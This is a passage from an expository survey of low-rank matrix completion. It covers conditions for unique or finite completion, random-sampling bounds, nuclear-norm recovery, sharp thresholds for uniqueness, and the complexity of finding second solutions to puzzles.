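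The known entries can fix a single missing entry without fixing the whole matrix, as with the backbone. Király, Theran and Tomioka treat the rank condition as a system of polynomial equations in the missing entries. Cosse (2026) restates their theorem in *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I*: whether the known entries fix a particular missing entry generically depends only on the rank and the positions of the entries, not on their values. The 5 by 5 pattern above, for example, fixes the centre but none of the other eight missing entries.

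Whether a pattern determines a positive semidefinite matrix can depend on the values of the entries. Garamvölgyi and colleagues cite a pattern that fixes one generic matrix of rank 2 but not another. The two matrices can differ in this way because some alternative solutions may involve complex numbers, and those solutions don't count if the entries must be real.

### Counting constraints on the columns

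Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015), in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, tried to find an exact rule for finite completability that needs only counting. Every column of a rank-r matrix is a combination of r fixed columns. The set of all such combinations, the *column space*, has r(m − r) degrees of freedom, where m is the number of rows. Once we know the column space, r known entries are enough to complete a column. Each further known entry in that column puts one constraint on the column space, involving r + 1 rows.

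A finitely completable pattern must therefore supply r(m − r) constraints that are not concentrated in too few rows. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues required any k of these constraints to together involve at least k/r + r rows, and presented this condition as necessary and sufficient.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The 5 by 5 pattern meets it but has infinitely many completions. The pattern supplies the required six constraints, which involve rows {1,2,3}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,5}, {3,4,5} and {3,4,5}. Any three of these constraints involve at least four rows, and any five involve all five rows.

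Tsakiris (2020), in *Low-Rank Matrix Completion Theory via Plücker Coordinates*, had already found errors in the proof that the published corrections did not address. Tsakiris proved a narrower result, which covers the versions of the original theorems that later papers mostly use. Suppose every column has at least r known entries and we can divide the columns into r groups that each supply m − r constraints. If any k constraints from the same group together involve at least k + r rows, the pattern is finitely completable. With r + 1 such groups, the completion is unique among generic matrices.

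These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Tsakiris gives an example for 6 by 5 matrices of rank 2 with 18 known entries, the minimum for that size and rank. The pattern doesn't meet the condition for uniqueness, but a computer algebra program found that its completion is unique. Tsakiris conjectured that the condition for finite completability becomes necessary once every row and column has at least r + 1 known entries. Nicklasson and Tsakiris later found a counterexample, a pattern for 9 by 9 matrices of rank 4.

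### Conditions that guarantee a unique completion

Garamvölgyi and colleagues also prove that knowing at least (n + d + 1)/2 entries in each row is enough to determine a generic positive semidefinite n by n matrix of rank d, however those entries are arranged. This requires n to exceed a bound that grows no faster than a multiple of d². The proof rules out only other positive semidefinite matrices of rank d with the same known entries, but they expect the result to hold for symmetric matrices in general.

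For n = 1,000 and d = 5, the condition requires 503 known entries per row, assuming that 1,000 is large enough for rank 5. This is more than half of the matrix, whereas a symmetric matrix of this size and rank has only 4,990 degrees of freedom. Yet 502 per row would not always be enough. For example, we might know every entry within each of two groups of 502 indices that share four indices. The known entries determine each group's coordinates in five-dimensional space up to rotations and reflections. The four shared indices then fix one group relative to the other up to a single reflection, so two completions remain.

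For rectangular matrices, the guarantee depends on how well connected the row-column graph is. A graph is *k-connected* if it has more than k dots and stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 of them. Garamvölgyi and colleagues prove that for each rank d there is a k such that the known entries determine a generic matrix of rank d whenever the row-column graph is k-connected. This k grows no faster than a multiple of d³ and doesn't depend on the size of the matrix.

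A guarantee of this kind must require the graph to be at least 2d²-connected when d is 2 or more, because they also construct (2d² − 1)-connected patterns with infinitely many completions. For rank 5, one such pattern consists of 100 fully known blocks of 49 by 49 in a 4,900 by 4,900 matrix. Another 2,450 known entries link the blocks, since each block has 49 links and each link joins two blocks. As with the two quarters earlier, joining one block to another takes 25 independent facts, so joining all 100 takes 99 × 25 = 2,475. The links are therefore at least 25 facts short, even though the pattern is 49-connected and has almost five times as many known entries as the matrix has degrees of freedom.

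Garamvölgyi and colleagues conjecture that a 2d²-connected pattern is always finitely completable. In 2025 they knew of no full characterization of the uniquely completable patterns for any rank above 1. Even for finite completability, Nicklasson and Tsakiris list complete answers only for ranks 1, 2, m − 2 and m − 1, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix.

### What "generic" leaves out

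All these results for rank 2 and above concern generic matrices. Garamvölgyi and colleagues call a matrix generic if it has coordinates that satisfy no polynomial equation with integer coefficients, apart from trivial ones such as 0 = 0. Taken literally, this excludes every matrix of whole numbers. Each entry is the inner product of two sets of coordinates, so an entry of 15 means that the coordinates satisfy a polynomial equation with integer coefficients.

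Tsakiris's definition is less strict. For each pattern, it excludes only the matrices that satisfy certain polynomial equations, so a table of whole numbers can still qualify. Tsakiris considers it extremely unlikely that a matrix in a real application would satisfy these equations. But the equations are too complicated to write out, so an analyst can't simply check. The obvious danger is a table with repeated rows or, as in the 2 by 2 example at the start, with zeros.

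A matrix can also be generic but close to an exception. Take a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank one in which one row and one column have coordinates close to 1 and all the others have coordinates close to 0.001. It has no zeros, so any connected pattern determines it. But nearly all its entries are about 0.000001. Recorded to five decimal places, they become zeros, and the pattern may no longer determine the matrix. Results on random sampling usually assume an even spread instead, which is called incoherence. Garamvölgyi and colleagues point out that being generic doesn't imply incoherence, or the reverse.

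## How many random entries recover a low-rank matrix

The conditions in the previous section take the positions of the known entries as given. Here, the known entries are a random sample in which every cell is equally likely to appear. The sample size needed to recover the matrix depends on how evenly its information is spread over its rows and columns.

### Incoherence

A rank-one matrix with a single nonzero entry needs a far larger random sample than one with no zeros, such as a matrix whose entries are all equal. A random 10% of the cells misses the nonzero entry nine times in ten. The sampled entries are then all zero, so they also fit the all-zero matrix.

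Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, express this difference as a number. For an n by n matrix of rank r, it is

μ = (n/r) × the largest of the values ‖Peᵢ‖².

Here eᵢ is the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and P replaces a list with the closest combination of the matrix's columns. The squared length ‖Peᵢ‖² is the share of row i. The shares of all n rows add up to r, so μ is the largest share divided by the average share. Column shares are defined in the same way, and the μ of a matrix is the larger of its row and column values. It ranges from 1, when all shares are equal, to n/r. A matrix with a small μ is *incoherent*.

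In a rank-one matrix, a row's share is its squared coordinate divided by the sum of all the rows' squared coordinates. If all the entries are equal, μ is 1, and if only one is nonzero, μ is n. The matrix with rows (2, 6) and (5, 15) has row coordinates 2 and 5 and column coordinates 1 and 3. The largest row share is 25/29 and the largest column share is 9/10, so μ = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 with random, normally distributed coordinates isn't perfectly even, and its μ is usually between 4 and 5.

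A row with a share of 1 is not a combination of the other rows, so they cannot be used to fill in its missing entries. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, give the example of a matrix whose first row is arbitrary and whose other rows are all zero. Even a random sample of 95% of the cells would miss about 50 of the 1,000 entries in the first row, and these could not be recovered from the observed cells.

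### Why random sampling needs extra entries

Each row and column of a generic rank-r matrix needs at least r known entries. Random draws take a long time to reach the last few rows because most draws land in rows already reached. In the same way, in the *coupon-collector problem*, someone who buys random cards gets many duplicates and needs about n log n purchases to complete a set of n cards, or roughly 7,500 for 1,000 cards.

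A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has 9,975 degrees of freedom, but it takes about 16,000 randomly sampled entries to have a 50% chance that every row and column contains at least five of them.

Some matrices of the same size and rank need far more entries, even with μ = 1. Candès and Tao (2009) consider matrices made of separate blocks in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*. Suppose five 200 by 200 blocks of ones lie along the diagonal and all the other entries are zero. Only the 200 ones in each row are informative. If the sample misses all of them in some row, reversing the signs in that row gives a different matrix that fits the sample and has the same rank and μ. The sample must therefore include at least one of the ones in every row, which takes about five times as many entries as including at least one entry of any kind in every row.

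If μ is larger, the blocks can be smaller and harder to hit. Candès and Tao conclude that no method can succeed with probability above 1 − δ on every matrix with a given r and μ unless the sample has at least about

μnr log(n/2δ)

entries. For n = 1,000, r = 5, μ = 1 and δ = 1/4, the precise form of their bound gives about 37,300, nearly four times the number of degrees of freedom.

### Replacing the rank with the nuclear norm

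Even when a sample fixes a matrix, we may have no practical way to find it. We could look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries, but Candès and Tao note that no known algorithm does this in practical time once n reaches about 10. Candès and Recht therefore minimize the nuclear norm instead.

Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r terms σuvᵀ, where σ is a positive number called a *singular value* and u and v are unit vectors. The matrix uvᵀ has rank one, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The u's of different terms are perpendicular, and so are the v's. The rank is the number of positive singular values, and the *nuclear norm* is their sum.

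The nuclear norm is convex, which means that the norm of a weighted average of two matrices is never more than the same weighted average of their norms. A search that keeps reducing it therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one, and standard semidefinite programming solves the problem efficiently.

*Recovering Low-Rank Matrices From Few Coefficients In Any Basis* (Gross, 2009) gives a rough argument for why minimizing the nuclear norm tends to produce a low-rank matrix. Take a symmetric 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 and choose axes in which it is diagonal, with five nonzero entries. The nuclear norm of any matrix is at least the sum of the absolute values on its diagonal. If we change the matrix, changes to the five nonzero diagonal entries may reduce this sum, but changes to the other 995 can only increase it. A typical change therefore increases the nuclear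 norm.

With very few known entries, the method can fail even when the solution is unique. Suppose we know every entry of the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (5, 15) except the 15. The missing entry must be 15 for the matrix to have rank one, which gives a nuclear norm of about 17.0. But filling in 2 gives a rank-two matrix with a nuclear norm of 11, the smallest possible. If the 2 is missing instead, minimizing the nuclear norm correctly gives 2. For a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one, the method works whenever the missing entry is smaller in absolute value than the one diagonally opposite.

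### How a certificate proves that the minimum is unique

To prove that the true matrix M has the smallest nuclear norm, we must rule out every other matrix that fits the known entries. A single suitable matrix Y, called a *dual certificate*, can rule them all out.

Let E be the matrix obtained from M by replacing every singular value with 1. Let T be the set of first-order changes to M that come from changing its row and column coordinates, as in the Jacobian test. We can split any matrix into a part in T and a part perpendicular to T. Y is a certificate if it meets three conditions:

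- Y is zero in every cell where M is unknown.
- The part of Y in T equals E.
- The largest singular value of the other part, s, is less than 1.

Any other matrix that fits the known entries has the form M + H, where H is zero in every known cell. Multiplying Y and H cell by cell and adding the products therefore gives zero. Candès and Plan use this to show that

‖M + H‖ ≥ ‖M‖ + (1 − s)‖H′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the nuclear norm and H′ is the part of H outside T. The nuclear norm therefore rises unless H lies entirely in T. The Jacobian test covers that remaining case: if M passes it, no nonzero change in T leaves all the known entries as they were.

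For the matrix with rows (15, 5) and (6, 2), where the 2 is unknown, the certificate is

```
0.865  0.341
0.391  0
```

Here s is 2/15, so by the inequality, changing the missing entry by h raises the nuclear norm by at least 0.76|h|. When the 15 is missing instead, the first two conditions require s to be 15/2, so no certificate exists.

A certificate proves that a matrix has the smallest nuclear norm, but not that it is the true matrix. In the failed example, 2 does minimize the nuclear norm. A certificate alone also does not rule out another rank-r matrix that fits the known entries and has a larger nuclear norm.

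### Building a certificate in steps

Candès and Tao needed more than 30 pages of calculations to show that a certificate usually exists. Gross found a much shorter proof while working on quantum-state tomography, the task of inferring a quantum system's state from measurements.

An obvious first attempt is to keep the entries of E in the known cells, set the rest to zero, and scale up the result to make up for the missing cells. On average this gives E, but the random errors are slightly too large. Gross instead divides the known cells into batches and corrects the errors as he goes:

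1. Use the first batch to make a scaled-up estimate of E.
2. Find the part of the estimate in T and subtract it from E. The difference is the remaining error.
3. Use the next batch to estimate this error, and add the result to the first estimate.
4. Repeat with new batches until the error is small enough.

Gross calls this the *golfing scheme* because each step, like a golf stroke, starts where the last one ended. With high probability, each step at least halves the remaining error. The steps also add at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to the largest singular value of the part outside T, so that value stays below 1/2.

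The result doesn't fully satisfy the second condition, because its part in T is close to E but not equal to it. Gross proves that this is enough, since the small error can't cancel the increase in the nuclear norm. For n = 1,000 and r = 5, his version takes 23 steps. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, adapts the argument to sampled entries and needs six steps.

Each batch needs on the order of μnr log n entries, and the number of batches grows like log n, so the total grows like n log² n. The construction shows that a certificate exists, but it isn't part of the recovery method because it uses E, which depends on the unknown matrix.

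### From n^1.2 to almost n

Candès and Recht proved in 2008 that nuclear norm minimization recovers the matrix with high probability from Cμn^1.2 r log n random entries, where C is an unspecified constant. This bound holds when r is at most n^0.2/μ, which allows ranks up to 3 when n is 1,000. For higher ranks, the exponent on n rises to 1.25.

A year later, Candès and Tao reduced the number to Cμ²nr log⁶ n, under a stricter version of incoherence. This bound grows almost in proportion to n, but if both constants were the same and μ were 1, it would be smaller than the earlier bound only when n exceeded about 10^52.

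The golfing scheme reduced log⁶ n to log² n, and Recht also gave an explicit constant. For an n by n matrix, Recht's theorem requires more than

64 max(μ, μ₁²) nr log²(2n)

entries, where μ₁ measures the largest entry of E. For n = 1,000, r = 5 and μ = μ₁ = 1, this is about 18.5 million, although the matrix has only a million entries. At rank 5 the theorem guarantees nothing until n is at least about 41,000.

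Experiments suggest that far fewer entries are enough. In a shorter version of *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2012) tested many combinations of rank and sample size on 50 by 50 matrices, running 50 trials of each. Results looked similar for other matrix sizes, and Candès and Recht concluded that the theoretical bounds may be rather conservative.

The condition on μ₁, known as joint incoherence, excludes many evenly spread matrices. In the matrix with five blocks of ones, μ is 1 but μ₁² is 5, so Recht's bound is five times what μ alone would give. Chen (2013) proves in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* that the condition is unnecessary and that Cμnr log² n entries are enough. In Chen's tests on 900 by 900 matrices made of such blocks, the share of entries needed grew in proportion to the rank, as the new theorem predicts, rather than to its square.

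Gross extends the theory from single entries to other known facts, such as weighted sums of all the entries. With suitable weights, every low-rank matrix is incoherent, even one with a single nonzero entry. A random sample of these sums, of size proportional to nr log n, is then enough to recover the matrix.

### Faster methods with nearly the same guarantee

Minimizing the nuclear norm is slow for large matrices because the search covers all n² entries. Faster methods search only matrices of rank r, which they can store as row and column coordinates. For n = 1,000 and r = 5, that takes 10,000 numbers instead of a million. But this search is no longer convex, so it needs a good starting point. Until recently, the guarantees for common methods of this kind required the number of known entries to grow at least as fast as r².

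Cai, Lu and You (2026), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion*, prove that one such method needs only

Cμnr log n log(2μrκ)

entries, where κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. This exceeds the coupon-collector bound only by a constant and the factor log(2μrκ), which doesn't grow with n.

Algorithms usually start by setting the unknown entries to zero, scaling up the known ones and taking the closest matrix of rank r. The random errors in this estimate depend on the largest singular value, so they can hide the parts of the matrix with small singular values. Cai and colleagues show that, for some incoherent matrices, this method needs a number of entries proportional to κ² to get close enough to the true matrix.

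Their method first estimates the parts with large singular values and subtracts the estimate from the known entries. It then estimates what is left, where the random errors are smaller, and repeats this until the combined estimate is close to the true matrix. Each round reduces the error bound by a factor of four.

The method then solves linear equations, similar to those in the Jacobian test, for the change in the coordinates that best fits the known entries. Near the true matrix, each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.001 becomes about 0.000001.

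The table leaves out constants, so it compares only how the bounds grow.

| Result | Random entries | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | μn^1.2 r log n | rank at most n^0.2/μ |
| Candès and Tao | μ²nr log⁶ n | μ measures strong incoherence |
| Recht | max(μ, μ₁²) nr log² n | joint incoherence |
| Chen | μnr log² n | none |
| Cai and colleagues | μnr log n log(2μrκ) | rank known in advance |
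| Lower bound for any method | μnr log n | none |

For nuclear norm minimization, Cai and colleagues also list a bound of μnr log(2μr) log n, which is lower than Chen's when μr is small compared with n. All the recovery guarantees in the table assume that the matrix has rank exactly r, that every cell is equally likely to be in the sample and that the known entries are correct. Nuclear norm minimization doesn't require r as an input, but the method of Cai and colleagues does.

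The known entries can't confirm the rank, as in the 2 by 2 example at the start. Changing one entry raises the rank by at most one, so if a matrix of rank 5 fits the known entries, changing any one unknown entry by any amount gives another matrix that fits them and has rank 6 or less.

### Noise and approximately low rank

If the known entries contain small errors, we can't expect to recover the matrix exactly. Candès and Plan choose the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the recorded entries to within the expected size of the errors. They prove that if a suitable certificate exists, the error in the result is at most proportional to the error in the data. Their bound is about √n times the error that someone who already knew T would get.

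"Matrix Completion With Noise" reports an experiment that recovered 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of rank 2 from 20% of their entries. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, slightly more than the typical size of a true entry. The root-mean-square error was 0.24 per entry. The paper's theorem guarantees only that this error is below about 190. Noise in different entries partly cancels because the method fits about 4,000 degrees of freedom to 200,000 entries. However, a small average error doesn't guarantee that any particular entry is accurate.

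Real tables usually have only approximately low rank. Candès and Plan tested their method on a table of daily average temperatures recorded at 1,472 weather stations in 2008. The closest rank-2 matrix differs from the full table by 12.1%, measured as the size of the difference relative to the size of the table. From a random 30% of the entries, their method produced a table with an error of 16.6%. Even the best rank-2 approximation would leave most of this error.

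If a few entries are completely wrong, the errors no longer average out, and we have to separate a low-rank matrix from a matrix of errors that is mostly zeros. Chen shows that joint incoherence matters again here, even if every entry is recorded. Without it, no efficient method can separate the two matrices in general, assuming it is hard to find a small group of mutually linked points hidden in a random graph.

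## Sharp thresholds for a unique answer

As the sample grows, the solution often becomes unique suddenly. A few per cent more random anchors, or even a few more measurements in total, can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The bounds in the previous section give only the order of magnitude of a sufficient sample, so they don't show how sudden this change is.

### More anchors never hurt

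Adding a correct anchor can rule out rival solutions but can't create new ones. Uniqueness is therefore *monotone*, meaning that if a set of anchors fixes the solution, so does every set that contains it. If we reveal each place independently with probability p, the chance of a unique solution never falls as p increases.

This alone limits how slowly the chance of a unique solution can rise. Suppose that revealing a random share p of the facts gives a 50% chance of uniqueness. Seven independent samples of this kind together reveal at most a share 7p, and the chance that none of them fixes the solution is 1/2⁷, which is under 1%. So raising the chance from 50% to 99% never takes more than seven times as many anchors.

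Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved a general bound of this kind. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, found a narrower one for properties that are also *symmetric*. Uniqueness is symmetric if, for any two places, some rearrangement moves one to the other without affecting which sets of anchors fix the solution. For N places, if a share p gives a probability above ε, then a share of

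p + C log(1/2ε) / log N

gives a probability above 1 − ε, where C is the same constant for every problem.

The proof uses the *influence* of a place, which is the probability that the solution is unique if that place is revealed but not otherwise. The probability of uniqueness rises with p at a rate equal to the sum of all the influences. By an earlier theorem, at least one place has an influence of order t log N / N, where t is the probability that the solution is unique or the probability that it isn't, whichever is smaller. All places have the same influence by symmetry, so the sum is at least of order t log N, and the probability of uniqueness rises steeply.

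Without symmetry, a single statement can determine whether the solution is unique. If constraints already fix 999 of 1,000 statements, the solution is unique exactly when we anchor the remaining one. This happens with probability p, so the chance of a unique solution rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p increases.

A generic low-rank matrix meets the symmetry condition, because we can move any cell to any other by reordering rows and columns. The cyclic Latin square also meets it, because shifting its rows and columns and relabelling the symbols gives the same square. A typical Sudoku grid doesn't, because some of its cells belong to more small difference sets than others. Real clue sets break the other conditions. Puzzle setters don't choose cells independently, customers rate popular films more often than obscure ones, and a false anchor can exclude the true solution.

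Even when the conditions hold, the theorem is weak at practical sizes. For a million places, it allows the rise from a 1% to a 99% chance of a unique answer to take up to 28C percentage points, while a low-rank matrix may need only 1% or 2% of its entries to be known. Friedgut and Kalai also prove a stronger version for small p, but for low-rank matrices it still allows a transition about as wide as p itself. More precise results need a separate analysis of each problem.

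### Random parity equations

Suppose there are n yes/no unknowns. For each measurement, we choose a random subset, including each unknown with probability one half, and learn whether the number of true unknowns in the subset is odd or even.

An equation is redundant if it follows from earlier ones. If we have j independent equations, we can already work out the answer for 2^j of the 2^n possible subsets, so the next equation is redundant with probability 2^(j−n). This is negligible at first, but it reaches 1/4 when we need two more independent equations and 1/2 when we need one. The probability that none of the first n equations is redundant is

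1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

Each extra equation then roughly halves the chance of failure:

| Equations beyond n | Chance of a unique solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9% |
| 1 | 57.8% |
| 2 | 77.0% |
| 3 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

These figures are almost the same for 100 unknowns as for a million. Each equation rules out a given wrong assignment with probability one half, so the assignment fits n + k equations with probability 1/2^(n+k). There are 2^n − 1 wrong assignments, so the chance that any of them fits is below 1/2^k, whatever n is. *A Simple Proof for the Existence of "Good" Pairs of Nested Lattices* (2012) gives this argument for arithmetic modulo any prime. For real unknowns and normally distributed weights, n equations are enough with probability 1, because such a square system almost never contains a redundant equation, as *The rank of sparse random matrices* (2019)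 notes.

The transition comes much later if each equation involves only three unknowns. An unknown that appears in no equation can be true or false, and among 1,000 unknowns, about 50 appear in none of the first 1,000 equations. It takes about 2,400 equations to have an even chance of including every unknown, and this number grows like (n log n)/3 for n unknowns. *A note on the rank of a sparse random matrix* (Frieze, Pegden and Cooper, 2019) determines the threshold for systems of this kind, and for large n, only these missing unknowns delay uniqueness.

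Most of the unknowns become fixed much earlier. An unknown stays open when every equation containing it also contains another open unknown. Because of this, above about 917 equations the share x of fixed unknowns satisfies x = 1 − e^(−3x²m/n), where m is the number of equations. With 1,000 equations, x is about 0.92. Fixing the last 8% takes another 1,400 equations.

### The last point with too few links

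Similarly, if we add links to a large graph one at a time in random order, the graph almost always becomes connected at the moment its last isolated point gains a link. *Sharp threshold for rigidity of random graphs* (Lew, Nevo and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to sensor networks. With high probability, a large random network in d dimensions becomes rigid as soon as every sensor has at least d known distances, and globally rigid as soon as every sensor has at least d + 1.

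It can't become globally rigid any sooner, because a sensor with only d known distances also has a mirror-image position. The theorem shows that once no such sensor remains, there is almost never any other obstacle. Counting the points with too few links gives these estimates for 1,000 points:

| Property | Links every point needs | Average links per point, for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 1 | 7.3 |
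| Rigid in the plane | 2 | 9.6 |
| Globally rigid in the plane | 3 | 11.7 |
| Globally rigid in space | 4 | 13.5 |

An average of 11.7 links per point means about 5,800 distances, compared with the 1,998 that are enough if we can choose them.

The proof starts with a group of at least 5/9 of the sensors in which measuring another distance would remove no degree of freedom. Lew and colleagues show that such a group exists once there are 10d²n random distances. They also show that when every sensor has at least d distances, any set of up to half the sensors includes one with d distances to sensors outside the set. Fewer than half the sensors are outside the group, so one of them has d distances to sensors inside it, which is enough to attach it rigidly. Repeating this step attaches the rest. In the plane, the last sensor gets its second distance before 10d²n distances have been measured unless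 there are more than about 10³² sensors, so the theorem does not guarantee the result for realistic networks and serves only as a guide.

As with the parity equations, most of the structure forms early. *Combinatorial sufficient conditions for graph rigidity and applications to random graphs* (Krivelevich, Lew and Michaeli, 2026) describes when a rigid part containing a fixed share of the sensors first appears. By their criterion, this happens in the plane at an average of about 3.6 distances per sensor.

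If the number of dimensions grows with the number of links, the point with the fewest links is not always the obstacle. A network of n points with an average of D links per point has Dn/2 links, enough for only about D/2 dimensions. Peled and Peleg (2024), in *On the Rigidity of Random Graphs in high-dimensional spaces*, show that every point has more than D/2 links once D exceeds about 6.5 log n, so the total number of links is then the limit.

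### Is the same true of matrices?

*The number of realisations of a random graph* (Dewar, Nixon and Smith, 2026) considers generic positive semidefinite matrices of rank d whose diagonal entries we know. As we reveal other entries at random, the number of completions almost always becomes finite as soon as every row has at least d known entries, including the one on the diagonal. A row with exactly d known entries has two possible sets of coordinates, which are mirror images, so it doubles the number of completions. The completion becomes unique as soon as every row has at least d + 1 known entries.

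For rectangular matrices, only the approximate number of entries has been proved. Garamvölgyi and colleagues show that about m log m random entries determine a generic matrix with m rows and a proportional number of columns. The rank affects only a smaller term, of order m log log m, but this term still matters at practical sizes. The coupon-collector count for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is about 8,000 entries at rank 1 and 16,000 at rank 5. The lower bound for incoherent matrices is instead proportional to the rank, but it comes from block matrices full of zeros, which are not generic.

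Experiments suggest that the exact result holds for rectangular matrices too. Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012), in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, added random entries to 100 by 100 patterns in 100 trials. At rank 3, the chance that every row and column had at least three known entries was almost identical to the chance that the pattern was finitely completable. Both chances passed one half at about 1,000 known entries, while nuclear norm minimization needed about 2,200.

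They also tested patterns with exactly 2r known entries in every row and column. These became finitely completable almost as soon as the number of entries reached the number of degrees of freedom. If this holds for larger matrices, 10,000 evenly spread entries would usually be enough for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5, rather than 16,000 scattered at random.

The gap between the number of entries that determine a solution and the number we need to find it may be larger for *tensors*. These are tables with three or more indices, such as ratings by customer, film and month. Hamaguchi and Tanigawa (2024) prove in *Sample Complexity of Low-rank Tensor Recovery from Uniformly Random Entries* that about n log n random entries determine a generic n by n by n tensor of fixed low rank. They know of no efficient method that recovers the tensor from so few entries, and earlier guarantees required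 more than n^1.5.

### The threshold for a convex method

Convex methods have their own thresholds. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) locates them for measurements that are weighted sums of all the unknowns, with random normally distributed weights. Suppose there are d unknowns and m measurements, and the method chooses the solution that fits the measurements and has the smallest value of a convex function f. It fails exactly when we can change the true solution without affecting any measurement or increasing f.

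The directions in which we can take a small step without increasing f form the *descent cone*. The changes that affect no measurement form a randomly oriented subspace of dimension d − m. If the cone were a subspace of dimension k, the two would almost surely meet only at zero when m was at least k. A cone behaves almost the same way, with its *statistical dimension* δ in place of k. δ is the average squared distance from the origin to the point in the cone closest to a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates. For a subspace, this is the ordinary dimension. For the cone of vectors with no negative coordinates, it is d/2, because on average half of the random vector's coordinates are negative and become zero.

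Amelunxen and colleagues prove that, with m measurements of d unknowns, the method succeeds at most 1% of the time if m is below δ − 7√d and at least 99% of the time if m is above δ + 7√d. For example, if 50,000 of a million unknowns are nonzero and the method minimizes the sum of absolute values, δ is about 204,000. The method then almost always fails with 197,000 measurements and almost always succeeds with 211,000. Only 50,001 measurements are needed to rule out every other solution with at most 50,000 nonzero values, so between 50,001 and about 200,000 measurements the method usually misses the sparse solution even though it is unique.

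In tests on vectors of length 100 and on 30 by 30 low-rank matrices, the predicted threshold almost coincided with the point at which half the attempts succeeded. The theorem doesn't cover matrix completion, because it assumes that each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the entries, and matrix completion reveals entries one at a time.

### Partly erased Latin squares

In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000) studied how the number of clues affects a puzzle's difficulty. They erased random cells from randomly generated Latin squares, so every puzzle had at least one solution. As they erased more cells, the backbone (the share of blanks with the same value in every solution) fell abruptly from nearly 100% to nearly zero. For squares of order 30 to 57, the drop happened when between 20% and 45% of the cells were blank.

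The puzzles were hardest around this drop, both for a program that searches systematically and for one that repeatedly adjusts a complete guess. Achlioptas and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A systematic search soon runs into a contradiction after a wrong guess when the clues fix almost everything, and it has many solutions to find when they fix almost nothing. Between these extremes, an early guess can easily be wrong, and the search may take a long time to discover the mistake.

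We can estimate the chance of a unique solution, which they didn't measure, by counting intercalates. A random square of order n has about n²/4 of them. If a share h of the cells is blank, about n²h⁴/4 intercalates are completely blank, and each gives a second solution. At order 30, the chance of a unique solution is therefore about 99% when 8% of the cells are blank, about 50% when 24% are, and at most 1% when 38% are.

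This transition is gradual, running from about 70 blanks to 340. In *Sharp Thresholds of Graph properties, and the k-sat Problem*, Friedgut shows that random graphs have gradual thresholds only when a property is nearly equivalent to containing one of a few small patterns. Here the small pattern is a blank intercalate. One is enough to allow a second solution, but it leaves only four cells open, so the backbone can stay close to 100% after the solution stops being unique.

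### Judging one particular set of anchors

A threshold helps someone decide how many random anchors to collect. Once they have a particular set, the positions of the anchors matter more than their number. Suppose an analyst has 16,000 random entries of a generic 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5. Before looking at the positions, the analyst can only say that the chance of a unique completion is about one half. If some row has only four known entries, the completion is not unique. If every row and column has at least five, the experiments suggest that the pattern is very probably good enough, and the Jacobian test can check whether the number of completions is finite.

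The number of known entries per row is good evidence of a unique completion only because the sample is random. The two fully known quarters in the earlier example include 500 entries in every row and column but leave infinitely many completions.

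## How hard it is to check that the clues suffice

The Jacobian test is fast because it applies to typical matrices with a given pattern of known entries. Someone may instead need an answer about one particular puzzle, and the difficulty then depends on the question. They may want to find a solution, check whether a solution they already have is the only one, determine without a known solution whether exactly one exists, or find the fewest clues that would leave only one.

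### Finding a second solution

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *NP* is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast method can check. "Does this puzzle have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid is such a proof. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Completing Sudoku grids of arbitrary size is NP-complete. Whether fast methods exist for such problems is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. The hardness results below assume that no such methods exist, as most researchers believe.

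Finding a second solution to a puzzle can be hard even when one is already known. Yato and Seta (2003) call this task the *Another Solution Problem* in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*. They proved that Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is ASP-complete, which means that a fast translation turns any NP search problem into a Sudoku whose solutions match the original ones one to one. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) notes that deciding whether there is another solution is therefore NP-complete, however many solutions we already have, and that counting the solutions is as hard as counting them for any problem in NP.

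Knowing one solution need not make it easier to find a second. Suppose we want to know whether 100 true/false statements can satisfy a list of constraints. We add one more statement, z. If z is true, the original constraints apply, and if z is false, all the other statements must be false too. Making all 101 statements false is then a solution, and a second one exists exactly when the original constraints have a solution. A fast way to find a second solution would therefore also be a fast way to solve the original constraints.

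In other problems, finding a second solution is much easier or much harder than finding the first. Anyone with a round trip through a set of towns can reverse it to get a second. Every whole number above 1 has two obvious divisors, 1 and itself, but finding a third can be as hard as factoring the number. The difficulty of finding a second solution also depends on what counts as a solution. If a trip and its reverse count as the same, reversing no longer helps. In *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions*, Egidy, Glaßer and Godau prove that every combination of the two difficulties occurs in some search problem. They construct artificial problems for the proof, so it doesn't show how hard any particular puzzle is.

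### Refuting and proving uniqueness

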